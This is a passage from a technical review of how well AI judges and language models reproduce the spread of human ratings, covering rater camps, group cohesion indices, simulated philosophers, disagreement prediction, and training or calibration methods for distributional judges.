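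Each camp needs its own human floor because the floor depends on the number of raters. On an evenly split item, it is 0.09 for twenty raters and 0.12 for ten. When there are many scores, the worst will look bad partly by chance, so the report should give the number of camps, their sizes and an interval for each score. The group-by-group test by Omar and colleagues needs at least three ratings of every item from every group.

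### Known groups and discovered camps

Researchers often compare groups they already know, such as men and women, instead of searching for camps. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to check whether the members of such groups answer alike. *In-group cohesion* is Krippendorff's alpha among the group's members. *Cross-group cohesion* is the same kind of score for pairs of one member and one outsider. The *group association index* divides the first by the second, so a value of 1 means that members agree with each other no more than with outsiders.

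Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the index to ratings of chatbot safety. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes how 123 raters each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot. The project flagged 19 raters as unreliable. The other 104 marked each conversation as safe, unsafe or unsure on 16 criteria. Prabhakaran and colleagues counted a rater as judging a conversation unsafe if they marked it unsafe on at least one criterion.

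| Group | Raters | In-group | Cross-group | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| Camp A, invented dataset | 10 | 0.93 | −0.26 | – |

To test these figures, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffled the raters' demographic profiles but kept each person's answers together. This tests whether a known label matters, whereas shuffling the answers tests whether there are any camps at all. Age and gender had no significant effect on their own, but combining gender with race did reveal differences. White men agreed with one another unusually often, and White women unusually seldom. White men called conversations safe almost three times as often as unsafe, compared with about twice as often in the whole dataset. Only the White men's index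 remained significantly different from 1 after a correction for the number of tests, and that group had only nine raters.

None of these groups resembles the camps in the invented dataset. White men agree with each other at 0.218 and with everyone else at 0.173, so knowing that a rater is a White man helps only slightly in predicting the rater's answers. An index below 1 suggests that people who share the label belong in different camps, each with raters from outside the group.

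The index is also a ratio, which makes it unreliable when agreement is low. In a second dataset, on offensive posts, raters over 50 from China and culturally related countries had an index of 2.2, but the two cohesions behind it were only 0.137 and 0.061. For camp A, the ratio is meaningless because the cross-group cohesion is negative. Reporting the two cohesions separately is safer.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos propose another index, which compares the polarisation within a group with that in random groups of the same size. The comparison is sensible, but the sign of the published score is confusing. Their formula gives a negative score to a group that is more united than a random one, while they say a positive score indicates a group that disagrees with everyone else.

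Comparing a model with known groups has similar problems. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024), ratings from GPT-4o and Gemini correlated better with women's ratings of offensiveness in four datasets and with men's in another. In one dataset, whether the models correlated better with women or men depended on the sample of ratings.

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with 100 American raters on 400 rules of thumb about behaviour. It measured how many scale points each model's answer was from each group's most common answer, and concluded that models are closest to younger and richer people. All 11 models were closest to an age group under 40, but only eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000. The other three were closest to people earning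 under $30,000. The raters were estimating how many others would agree with each rule, and their agreement with each other was no better than chance (alpha = −0.03), so gaps between income groups could easily be noise. Shuffling the income labels among the raters would have tested this.

### One average for 66 countries

National surveys offer much larger samples. In an earlier study than the one described in the fifth section, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used 144 questions from the World Values Survey, with more than 1,000 respondents in each of 66 countries and regions. They asked eight models to state the share of people who would give each answer, without naming a country. Their alignment score is

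alignment = 1 − Wasserstein distance / (number of options − 1)

averaged over the questions. GPT-5 had the best average over all countries, at 0.862. The scores for single countries varied considerably. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt. Both numbers look high, but they correspond to distances of 0.103 and 0.214 of the scale's length, so the error for Egypt is about twice as large.

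Some countries are also easier to match than others, so Liu and colleagues calculated how well the average human distribution over all countries matches each one. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as this average for the United States and better for some other rich countries, but it did worse for most countries. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia were among the countries it matched best, but the human average matched them even better. Without this baseline, the model would seem to represent them unusually well. Researchers can apply the same baseline to camps by scoring the whole panel's distribution against each camp and checking whether the model does better or worse.

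A model with a low score may still have the information. Without any instructions about whom to represent, the eight models averaged 0.812 for China. When the researchers asked in Chinese, told the models to answer as people in China would, and showed them five real distributions, the average rose to 0.877. Some of that gain may come from the five examples, which show how spread out people's answers typically are. A country is a known group rather than a camp, and these scores don't show whether a model has captured the divisions within it.

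### Simulated philosophers

Personas can link answers to different questions, but the links may be wrong. To test this, Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, collected the profiles of 277 philosophers from a professional website, along with 5,281 of their answers to the 100 questions of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. They then told each model to answer as a philosopher with the same workplace, doctorate, specialities and interests as each real one. They tested six models and a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained further on philosophers' answers.

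The researchers coded answers from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). In the table, the variance is the average for a single question. The strongest link is the highest correlation between a professional characteristic, usually a speciality, and a view.

| | Questions answered | Variance | Strongest link | Variance in six components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 277 philosophers | 19% | 0.062 | 0.57 | 22.4% |
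| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 0.043 | 0.82 | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.042 | 0.79 | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained further | 67% | 0.028 | 0.71 | 33.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 0.029 | 0.79 | 29.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 63% | 0.028 | 0.66 | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 0.027 | 0.89 | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 49% | 0.026 | 0.93 | 28.9% |

The philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models' did. On ten questions, Claude gave every simulated philosopher the same answer.

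The models also relied heavily on philosophers' specialities. GPT-5.1's link of 0.93 was between specialising in the philosophy of biology and holding the biological view of personal identity, roughly the view that a person is a living organism. The full PhilPapers survey of 1,785 philosophers found no significant link, and the model may have connected the two because both names refer to biology. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models, the average difference was 69 points.

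Shi and Haupt contrast the 0.93 with 0.29, the strongest correlation they report for the full survey. The 0.29 may be too low. In the same survey, 77.8% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted theism, 60.8 percentage points more than other philosophers. If those specialists made up more than about 4% of respondents, that difference alone would produce a correlation above 0.29. GPT-5.1's correlation of 0.88 between specializing in the philosophy of religion and accepting theism at least has the right sign.

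The 0.57 for the smaller sample isn't a reliable benchmark either. Only about 53 of the 277 philosophers answered a typical question, and the researchers calculated about 9,000 correlations. With so few answers and so many correlations, chance alone would make the largest one roughly 0.5. For GPT-5.1, which answered more questions, chance would produce a maximum of roughly 0.3, so it is a poor explanation for the model's 0.93. But for some links, including the one for biology, fewer than five human specialists had answered the question. The simulated sample uses the same profiles, so it can't contain many more specialists, and a few personas who all give the same stereotyped answer can produce a very high correlation.

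The *principal components* in the last column describe how answers to different questions vary together. The first component is the weighted combination of questions that accounts for as much of the variance as possible, and each later one does the same with the variance that remains. In the invented dataset, items 3 and 4 form one component that accounts for 90% of the total variance (8 of 8.9). In the independent-draw model's answers, they form two components that account for 45% each.

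The models' first six components accounted for more of the variance than the philosophers' did, so the models' answers followed fewer patterns. The patterns also differed. The philosophers' main component combined questions about true contradictions, philosophical progress, possible worlds and uploading minds to computers. GPT-4o's and Claude's main components were mostly about consciousness, though Claude's also included arguments for God's existence. The correlations between the models' question weights and the philosophers' ranged from −0.02 to 0.08.

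This is the weakest part of the study, because 81% of the human answers are missing. If philosophers skipped questions at random, only about ten of them would have answered both questions in a typical pair. With ten people, the answers to two unrelated questions can easily have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 by chance. Even a perfect simulation would match such noisy correlations poorly. Philosophers also tend to answer questions in their own fields, where they may hold firmer views, which could raise the human variance. A fairer test would use a model's answers only where the real philosopher also answered.

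The models ran at a temperature of zero, so each persona gave only its most likely answer. Suppose a model would accept a view 55% of the time as a specialist and 45% of the time as anyone else. At temperature zero, every specialist accepts it and everyone else rejects it, so a difference of 10 percentage points becomes 100. The setting also removes variation between philosophers with the same profile. Repeated sampling could therefore weaken the links and, in many cases, increase the variance. The narrow spread is still credible, since it appears in all seven models and Ahn and colleagues found something similar in other surveys, but its exact size is uncertain.

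Shi and Haupt further trained Llama on 3,434 answers to the 2009 edition of the survey, teaching it to prefer each philosopher's real answer to the opposite one. Afterwards, the mix of strong and weak correlations between questions was closer to the human mix, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence falling from 0.155 to 0.062. But the variance also fell, from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions every persona now gave the same answer. The divergence also overstates the improvement, because it doesn't measure which questions are correlated. When the researchers compared the correlations pair by pair, the match with the human ones, itself measured as a correlation, rose only from 0.064 to 0.083.

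### Same observations, different priorities

Camps can form because people see different things in an item or because they give different weight to the same things. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes using pairs of chatbot replies. Seven people chose the better reply in each pair, then said which reply had more of two or three attributes, such as detail or humour. On 21 pairs on which AI judges had disagreed, two people chose the same reply 57.6% of the time but agreed about the attributes 92.8% of the time. When they chose different replies, they still agreed about the attributes 89.9% of the time. The experts in the third section hoped for similar agreement when they rated arguments whose conclusions they might dispute.

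The researchers picked the pairs and attributes by hand to make the differences easy to see, so the percentages don't measure how common this pattern is. The raters also gave their overall preference first, which could have influenced their other answers. On two control pairs, everyone preferred the same reply, but agreement on the attributes was only 84.7%.

A much larger test with AI judges gives a more mixed result. It covered 50,013 pairs of replies, 87 attributes and 21 models. Two of the models mostly chose whichever reply came second. Among the other 19, judges that preferred different replies still agreed on 85.9% of the attributes. In one pair, about a home workout, eight judges preferred the first reply and eleven the second, but all nineteen found the second more specific. However, these comparisons count an attribute only if each judge's answer stayed the same when the replies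 swapped places. Without that filter, judges agreed on attributes 76.5% of the time and on the better reply 76.7% of the time, so they no longer agreed more on attributes than on the better reply. Agreement was also lower on some of the attributes that mattered most. When all 21 judges were included, those that preferred different replies agreed about factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time.

To measure priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a weight for each attribute:

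probability of preferring reply A = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …))

Here, dₖ is 1 if reply A has more of attribute k, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if the judge gave no consistent answer. The weight wₖ is how much that attribute counts, and b is a general leaning towards A or B. The weights differed between judges but were stable when the researchers fitted them to different halves of the data. Replacing them with weights fitted to the preferences in each dataset, while keeping the judges' dₖ values, raised average agreement with those preferences from 66.5% to 72.0%.

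The same method could help researchers match a model to a camp. If the model detects the same qualities in a reply as the camp does but weights them differently, a few hundred of the camp's ratings might be enough to adjust it. Researchers could also cluster people by their weights instead of their answers, which would reveal camps even among raters who had judged different items, but this would take far more than 23 ratings per person.

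## What the tests show about AI judges

Studies that compare AI judges with the full distribution of human answers seem to disagree about how well the judges do. Three find that models misjudge how people's answers are split. A fourth finds that models and people struggle with the same texts, and concludes that their labels are about equally good.

### Predicting how raters will divide

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) had models predict what share of raters would call a post hateful, see a certain kind of emotion in it, or prefer one of two chatbot replies. They used five datasets with at least four raters per item, and models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. From each dataset they took 1,000 random items and 200 on which the minority answer got between a third and half of the votes.

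If a share p of raters says yes, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p). On the random items, the predicted variance correlated only weakly with the real variance. With no examples in the prompt, the correlation averaged between 0.10 and 0.37, depending on the dataset and the type of model. On the 200 divided items, the predicted shares were off by 19 to 29 percentage points on average, whereas answering 50% every time would be off by at most 17 points on any item.

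That rule has an unfair advantage because it assumes the items are divided, information the models weren't given. Selecting divided items also penalises models that are right about the wider population. If 80% of people would call a post hateful, five raters will still split three to two about a quarter of the time, and a prediction of 80% will then look wrong by at least 20 points.

Two small models, fine-tuned on thousands of human-labelled items, did better than the language models on some tasks. For hate speech, the better one's predicted variance correlated at 0.55 with the real variance, compared with 0.46 for the best language model. The other, ModernBERT, had the lowest error of any model on divided chatbot comparisons, at 9 points. But on random comparisons, its predicted variance was uncorrelated with the real variance (0.003). A model that predicted something near 50% for every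 comparison would produce the same pattern.

Ni and colleagues mainly tested whether reasoning helps. They compared ordinary chat models with *reasoning models*, which developers train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The reasoning model had the smaller error in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons on the divided items, but in 62% on the random items. The paper's conclusion that this kind of reasoning harms predictions of disagreement is therefore too broad. Asking chat models to reason step by step before answering helped on both sets.

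Ni and colleagues also read 40 items on which a reasoning model and a chat model made different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model assumed everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat model accounted for people's different backgrounds. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from a small sample of hand-picked differences.

The shares that models stated were closer to the human shares than those from repeated sampling in more than 90% of comparisons, though sampling was better at finding the majority label. However, the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label, so a model that followed it perfectly would give the majority label every time.

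### Labelling emotions

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues sampled 40 answers per text from each of four models for *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026). In one dataset, three to five raters had labelled each of 2,000 Reddit comments with one or more of 27 emotions, or as neutral. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human labels was 0.45 bits for Qwen3-8B, 0.56 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.59 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The entropy of a model's answers correlated with the entropy of the raters' answers at only 0.20 to 0.24.

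Small panels account for some of this. Suppose people are equally likely to see any of six emotions in a comment, and three raters name three different ones. A model that gives the true shares would still score 0.31. The researchers deliberately included many such comments, and in a quarter of the sample, no two raters had chosen the same label.

RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model trained on this dataset, had a divergence of 0.30 and an entropy correlation of 0.47, so noise can't explain the whole gap. RoBERTa's results may be inflated, though, because the researchers apparently sampled from the whole dataset, which could include comments it was trained on.

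The models had trouble even with clear cases, although the paper's title suggests that they get the labels right and only the uncertainty wrong. On comments where all the raters agreed, their divergence was between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Three of the four models overreported disapproval, by 16 to 27 percentage points. The models did best on emotions that people usually name outright. The correlation between the human and model shares was between 0.63 and 0.76 for gratitude, but between 0.06 and 0.18 for realization, which a reader has to infer from context.

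The second dataset had 2,000 sentences, which five to seven raters had scored from 1 to 5 for how pleasant and exciting they were to read and how in control they made the reader feel. Qwen3-8B had the lowest average error, at 0.41 points, mostly because its ratings stayed near the middle of the scale. Their standard deviations were 0.24 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for people. GPT-5.4-mini had a larger error, at 0.51, but its pleasantness ratings followed the human ones more closely, with a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.49 for Qwen3-8B.

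Inoshita and colleagues think caution also explains Qwen's lead on the Reddit comments. The evidence for that is weaker, because Qwen also had the highest entropy correlation there and the highest average correlation for individual emotions.

### Items with much and little consensus

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets with large numbers of participants, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires and the language inference items with 100 labels each. They scored 45 models on how much closer each came to the human distribution than an even split between the options would:

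score = 100 × (1 − TV from the model to people / TV from an even split to people)

The score's denominator is an average over the dataset, because otherwise the score would be undefined wherever people split evenly. A perfect model scores 100, and a model that always predicts an even split scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Companies have since replaced these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

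The more lasting result concerns *instruction tuning*, which trains a *base model*, one that only continues text, to be an assistant that follows instructions. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as people's answers became more evenly spread, and tuning lowered the score on the most divided questions. The correlation between this spread, measured as entropy, and the benefit was −0.94, but it was calculated from averages over groups of questions, which vary much less than single questions do.

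The researchers argue that tuning makes a model neglect other answers because it rewards finding one good one. That fits the narrow spreads in earlier sections, but two features of the test complicate it. The base models' distributions came from token probabilities and the tuned models' from stated shares, so the two groups differed in how they were measured as well as in how they were trained. Base models may also do well on divided questions only because their predictions are vague. None scored above 16, so on average they were only slightly better than an even split, which is nearly right when people are evenly divided.

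Longer reasoning didn't help here either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.5 with it, and asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step lowered its score from 34.6 to 33.1. Models did best on survey questions about attitudes and worst on manipulativeness, conspiracy beliefs and humour, where the leading models often did worse than simply assuming an even split of answers.

### Struggling with the same texts

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies that had sorted texts into two categories, such as about fiscal policy or not. The three authors, all doctoral students, labelled every text without discussing them. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, followed the same written instructions.

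In the seven studies where the coders agreed most, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an agreement with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven studies, the coders' alpha was 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44.

The researchers then set aside one coder at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. In the seven more reliable studies, the models matched the coder set aside on 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and 66% of those where they didn't. Some drop is unavoidable, because if people split 60 to 40 on a text, no label can match a random person's more than 60% of the time.

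The models also disagreed with each other more on the texts that divided the coders, which is a more informative finding because it is not mathematically inevitable. The measure of disagreement was *Gini impurity*, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models whose answer was yes. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the more reliable studies, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the coders were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. The figures for the other studies were 0.085 and 0.239. The 165 crowd workers who labelled a selection of the texts also disagreed more on those that had divided the coders, although they matched the coders less well than the models did.

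*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Three people answered each question about court opinions. The less they agreed, the more often models chose "Unknown/Hard to Say".

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a model's disagreement with a human label isn't automatically an error, and that quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coders over models. They suggest having several models label a small set of texts, checking by hand the texts they disagree on, and improving the instructions. If some texts remain ambiguous, researchers can report a range. For example, if 30 of 100 texts are clearly positive, 60 are clearly negative and 10 could be either, the positive share is between 30% and 40%.

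### How both findings can be true

A model can find the same items hard as people do and still misstate how people divide on them. Suppose two models estimate what share of people would call each of four comments toxic:

| | People | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Comment 2 | 90% | 97% | 90% |
| Comment 3 | 70% | 90% | 30% |
| Comment 4 | 55% | 80% | 45% |
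| Correlation with people's variance | – | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Average total variation | – | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Model 1 ranks the comments correctly from clearest to most disputed, but it underestimates the size of the minority on every one. Model 2 gets the variance exactly right on each comment, but it predicts the wrong majority on two of them. Both would pass a test of whether models are less certain where people disagree.

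The political science data contain a sign of Model 1's error. The published figures use Gini impurity, the chance that two models drawn at random with replacement give different labels. They allow a rough comparison with the coders after weighting by how many texts divided the coders and leaving out pairs of a model with itself. In the seven more reliable studies, two models disagreed on about 12% of texts and two coders on 13%. In the other seven, two models disagreed on about 15% and two coders on 25%. So the models agreed with each other considerably more than the people did in the studies where people disagreed most. Careless mistakes by the coders could explain part of the difference, but the models, some of them small and old, made mistakes too.

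The studies also require different amounts of precision. Nakamura and colleagues compare averages for two large groups of texts, and these averages can differ clearly even when a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to any single text. Ni and colleagues, like Inoshita and colleagues, test the model's uncertainty item by item, comparing it with human variance that is itself uncertain because the panels are so small.

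Differences between the tasks may also explain why the models did relatively well in the 14 studies and poorly on emotions. Political scientists write instructions so that every coder will apply a category in the same way, and they can give a model the same instructions. When people rate whether a joke is hateful or which reply is nicer, much of the disagreement comes from the raters themselves, and a model that gets only the text has no information about who they are. No one has tested both kinds of task with the same models and the same measures.

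### Data that would separate the explanations

Three raters can show that a text is disputed, but not whether people divide 55 to 45 or 80 to 20. A better study would collect about 40 ratings per item, use half of the ratings to identify disputed items, and compare the models with the other half. If the models' judgments reflect only which items people find hard, their variance will follow the human variance, but their total variation distance will stay well above the human floor, which is about 0.09 for twenty raters on an evenly split item. If their judgments also reflect how people divide, both scores will be good. Li and colleagues note that matching a distribution and ranking items by uncertainty can require different numbers of ratings, so a study should collect enough for whichever goal needs more.

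Such a study would still not explain why people disagree. One way to test whether unclear instructions are a cause is to improve them. Nakamura and colleagues did this for one of the 14 studies by adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. The three coders' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached between 0.54 and 0.64, though two small models got worse. The coders probably benefited from having written the new rules and labelled the same texts before. The models had neither advantage, so their improvement is better evidence that the old instructions were unclear.

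If people still disagree when the instructions are clear, they may have different priorities. Ratings of single attributes help to test this. In the study by Cao and colleagues, raters agreed about attributes far more often than about which reply was better, whereas unclear wording would probably lower both kinds of agreement. Repeating the ratings and checking whether raters fall into camps would add to the evidence.

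The same data would also expose plain mistakes, in which a model disagrees with nearly everyone on an item that nobody finds ambiguous.

### Training on the distribution

Most training teaches a model to give a single answer. If 60 raters say yes and 40 say no, the usual method raises the probability of yes as far as possible, so a model that learns this perfectly will always say yes. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judging with Confidence* that a judge should instead learn the full distribution of preferences in a chosen population.

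Chen and colleagues, whose work later appeared as *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), did this by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's. The divergence is smallest when the model gives yes 60% and no 40%. Their full formula is

loss = 0.8 × KL(human distribution‖model) + 0.2 × cross-entropy with the majority label

The second part of the method makes training more stable. A few raters give only a rough idea of the true distribution, so before each update the method shifts the human shares slightly in the direction that most increases the model's loss. This discourages the model from copying chance patterns in a small panel's ratings.

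The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of data and tested them on the 20% of items they held back. The table shows Qwen's divergence and the share of majority labels it matched.

| | Untrained | Trained on majority labels | Trained on distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference (SNLI) | 2.08, 83.1% | 0.72, 92.6% | 0.31, 93.0% |
| Language inference (MNLI) | 1.77, 83.5% | 0.74, 89.2% | 0.23, 89.0% |
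| Quality of summaries | 4.94, 22.7% | 0.74, 45.8% | 0.52, 46.6% |
| Chatbot comparisons | 3.36, 62.0% | 0.83, 63.0% | 0.68, 63.6% |

Training on distributions barely reduced ordinary accuracy. It helped most on language inference, where every item had five raters. Some of the chatbot comparisons had only one rater, which leaves no distribution to learn. The result for summaries is harder to interpret because the dataset combines ratings from experts and crowd workers. A later analysis found that the five crowd ratings were copies of one another in about half of the records, and that their averages were unrelated to the experts'. If Chen and colleagues included the crowd ratings in the target, the model was partly learning to match copied numbers.

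### Correcting a finished judge

Retraining a model takes computing power and access to its weights. A less demanding approach leaves the judge unchanged and adjusts its output. The simplest version raises the temperature to flatten the judge's distribution of answers. *Post-hoc Alignment of LLM-judges to Human Judgment Distribution* (Steindl, Voskarides and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible method called NAPHA. It sorts items into three groups by the entropy of the judge's distribution, then trains a small network for each group to convert that distribution into an estimate of the human one.

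Any method of this kind will give two summaries the same corrected distribution if the judge puts 95% on a rating of 4 for both, even if people agree about one summary and disagree about the other.

Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, try to avoid this by correcting the judge partway through its calculation. A language model processes a text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, to the next. The method has three steps:

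1. Read the hidden state at one layer, along with the judge's original scores for the possible ratings.
2. Use a small trained formula to predict a correction from them, made up of a few fixed patterns (usually eight) in different amounts.
3. Add the correction to the hidden state and let the remaining layers produce a new distribution.

Two summaries with the same original rating can have different hidden states, so they can receive different corrections. Training adjusts only the patterns and the formula, using the ranked probability score for rating scales and cross-entropy for unordered labels.

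The researchers tested this on 14 benchmarks and four judges from three model families. Most of the benchmarks had three to five raters per item. Their measure is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence in natural-log units, so its values aren't comparable with the figures for emotions. The table gives averages for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | What it changes | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
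| No correction | Nothing | 0.565 |
| Temperature | Output | 0.476 |
| NAPHA, using probabilities | Output | 0.449 |
| NAPHA, using their logarithms | Output | 0.396 |
| Dirichlet calibration | Output | 0.377 |
| Human-Residual Steering | One hidden state | 0.352 |
| Training on distributions | Model weights | 0.338 |

Dirichlet calibration is an older formula for remapping probabilities. For the rows on NAPHA and training on distributions, Lyu and colleagues wrote their own versions because neither original had public code. The table doesn't directly test the original NAPHA, because that method starts from a model's stated shares, not its token probabilities.

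Across all four judges, steering beat the best output correction in 46 of 52 comparisons, though by modest margins, even with the researchers picking that correction afterwards, separately for each benchmark. With Qwen, training on distributions did better than steering on 13 of the 14 benchmarks, but it adjusts about 10 million numbers, while steering adjusts at most 115,000.

None of these methods could get close to a distance of 0 with so few raters. If the whole population divides as the invented panel does on item 5 (20%, 60% and 20%), even a perfect model would have an average distance of 0.33 from panels of three. Much of the remaining 0.352 could therefore be noise from the small panels, and that noise could also partly explain why the methods look alike.

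Language inference provides a cleaner test because each test item had 100 raters. The judge's distance from the human distribution fell from 0.371 to 0.198, compared with 0.214 for the best output correction and about 0.04 for a perfect model. On an item where people split evenly between two answers, a distance of 0.371 corresponds to predicting about 94% for one of them, and 0.198 to about 77%. At 0.198, the judge is much less overconfident but still far from the human distribution.

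The gains held on new items from the same benchmark whose source texts had not appeared in training. In preliminary tests, they carried over poorly to other benchmarks, so each new task needs its own human ratings. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on judges available only through a company's interface.

Agreement with mean human ratings also improved, with the average Spearman correlation rising from 0.449 to 0.579 on the 11 benchmarks with rating scales. Some of that rise comes from training on these benchmarks, which the original judge did not have. Some previously accurate predictions got worse.

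A better distribution can also reduce the number of human ratings needed. On two datasets, Lyu and colleagues estimated average human ratings by combining the judge's predictions with human ratings for 10% of the items. With steering, the estimates were as precise as if the researchers had collected 38% or 39% more human ratings.

Wang, Zhang and Choi found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that, even without any training, the mean of a judge's distribution was a better guide than its most likely answer in every setting they tested.

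### A target with a single peak

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* also trains a model on a distribution, but for a different reason. The team behind LMCA wanted a judge that could score a critique without writing out its reasoning. The model, Qwen 3.6-27B, assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. Its rating is the probability-weighted average of the digits, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

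Training only on that average would leave a loophole. If an expert rates a critique 0.5, the model can match the rating by putting half its probability on the lowest digit and half on the highest, though it then regards the critique as either worthless or perfect. To prevent this, the team uses a bell-shaped target centred on the expert's rating. The target share for digit k is proportional to

exp(−(k − μ)² / 2σ²)

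where μ is the expert's rating on the digit scale and σ sets the width of the bell. The model minimises its cross-entropy with this target, so it has to put most of its probability near the expert's rating, and a near miss costs less than a large one.

Training reduced the ranking error on held-out critiques in all five random divisions of the data, and closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. In one division, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data. A longer run of twelve passes reduced it to 0.053, although it used 262 critiques instead of 343. In the longer run, the error on Mandarin translations of the test critiques also fell, from 0.098 to 0.055, so the model had learned more than the style of the English originals.

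Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the untrained model scored 29% of the very weak model-written critiques at 0.9 or higher, while the trained model scored none of them that high. The team had selected the model-written critiques partly with AI judges, which may have left in more of the critiques that AI judges misjudge.

The bell curve makes sense when there is one best rating and the expert may be slightly off. But its spread comes from a formula rather than a panel's ratings, so it doesn't measure how many people would disagree. On item 3 of the invented dataset, a judge trained on a narrow bell curve around the raters' mean would learn to answer 3, as the midpoint model does.
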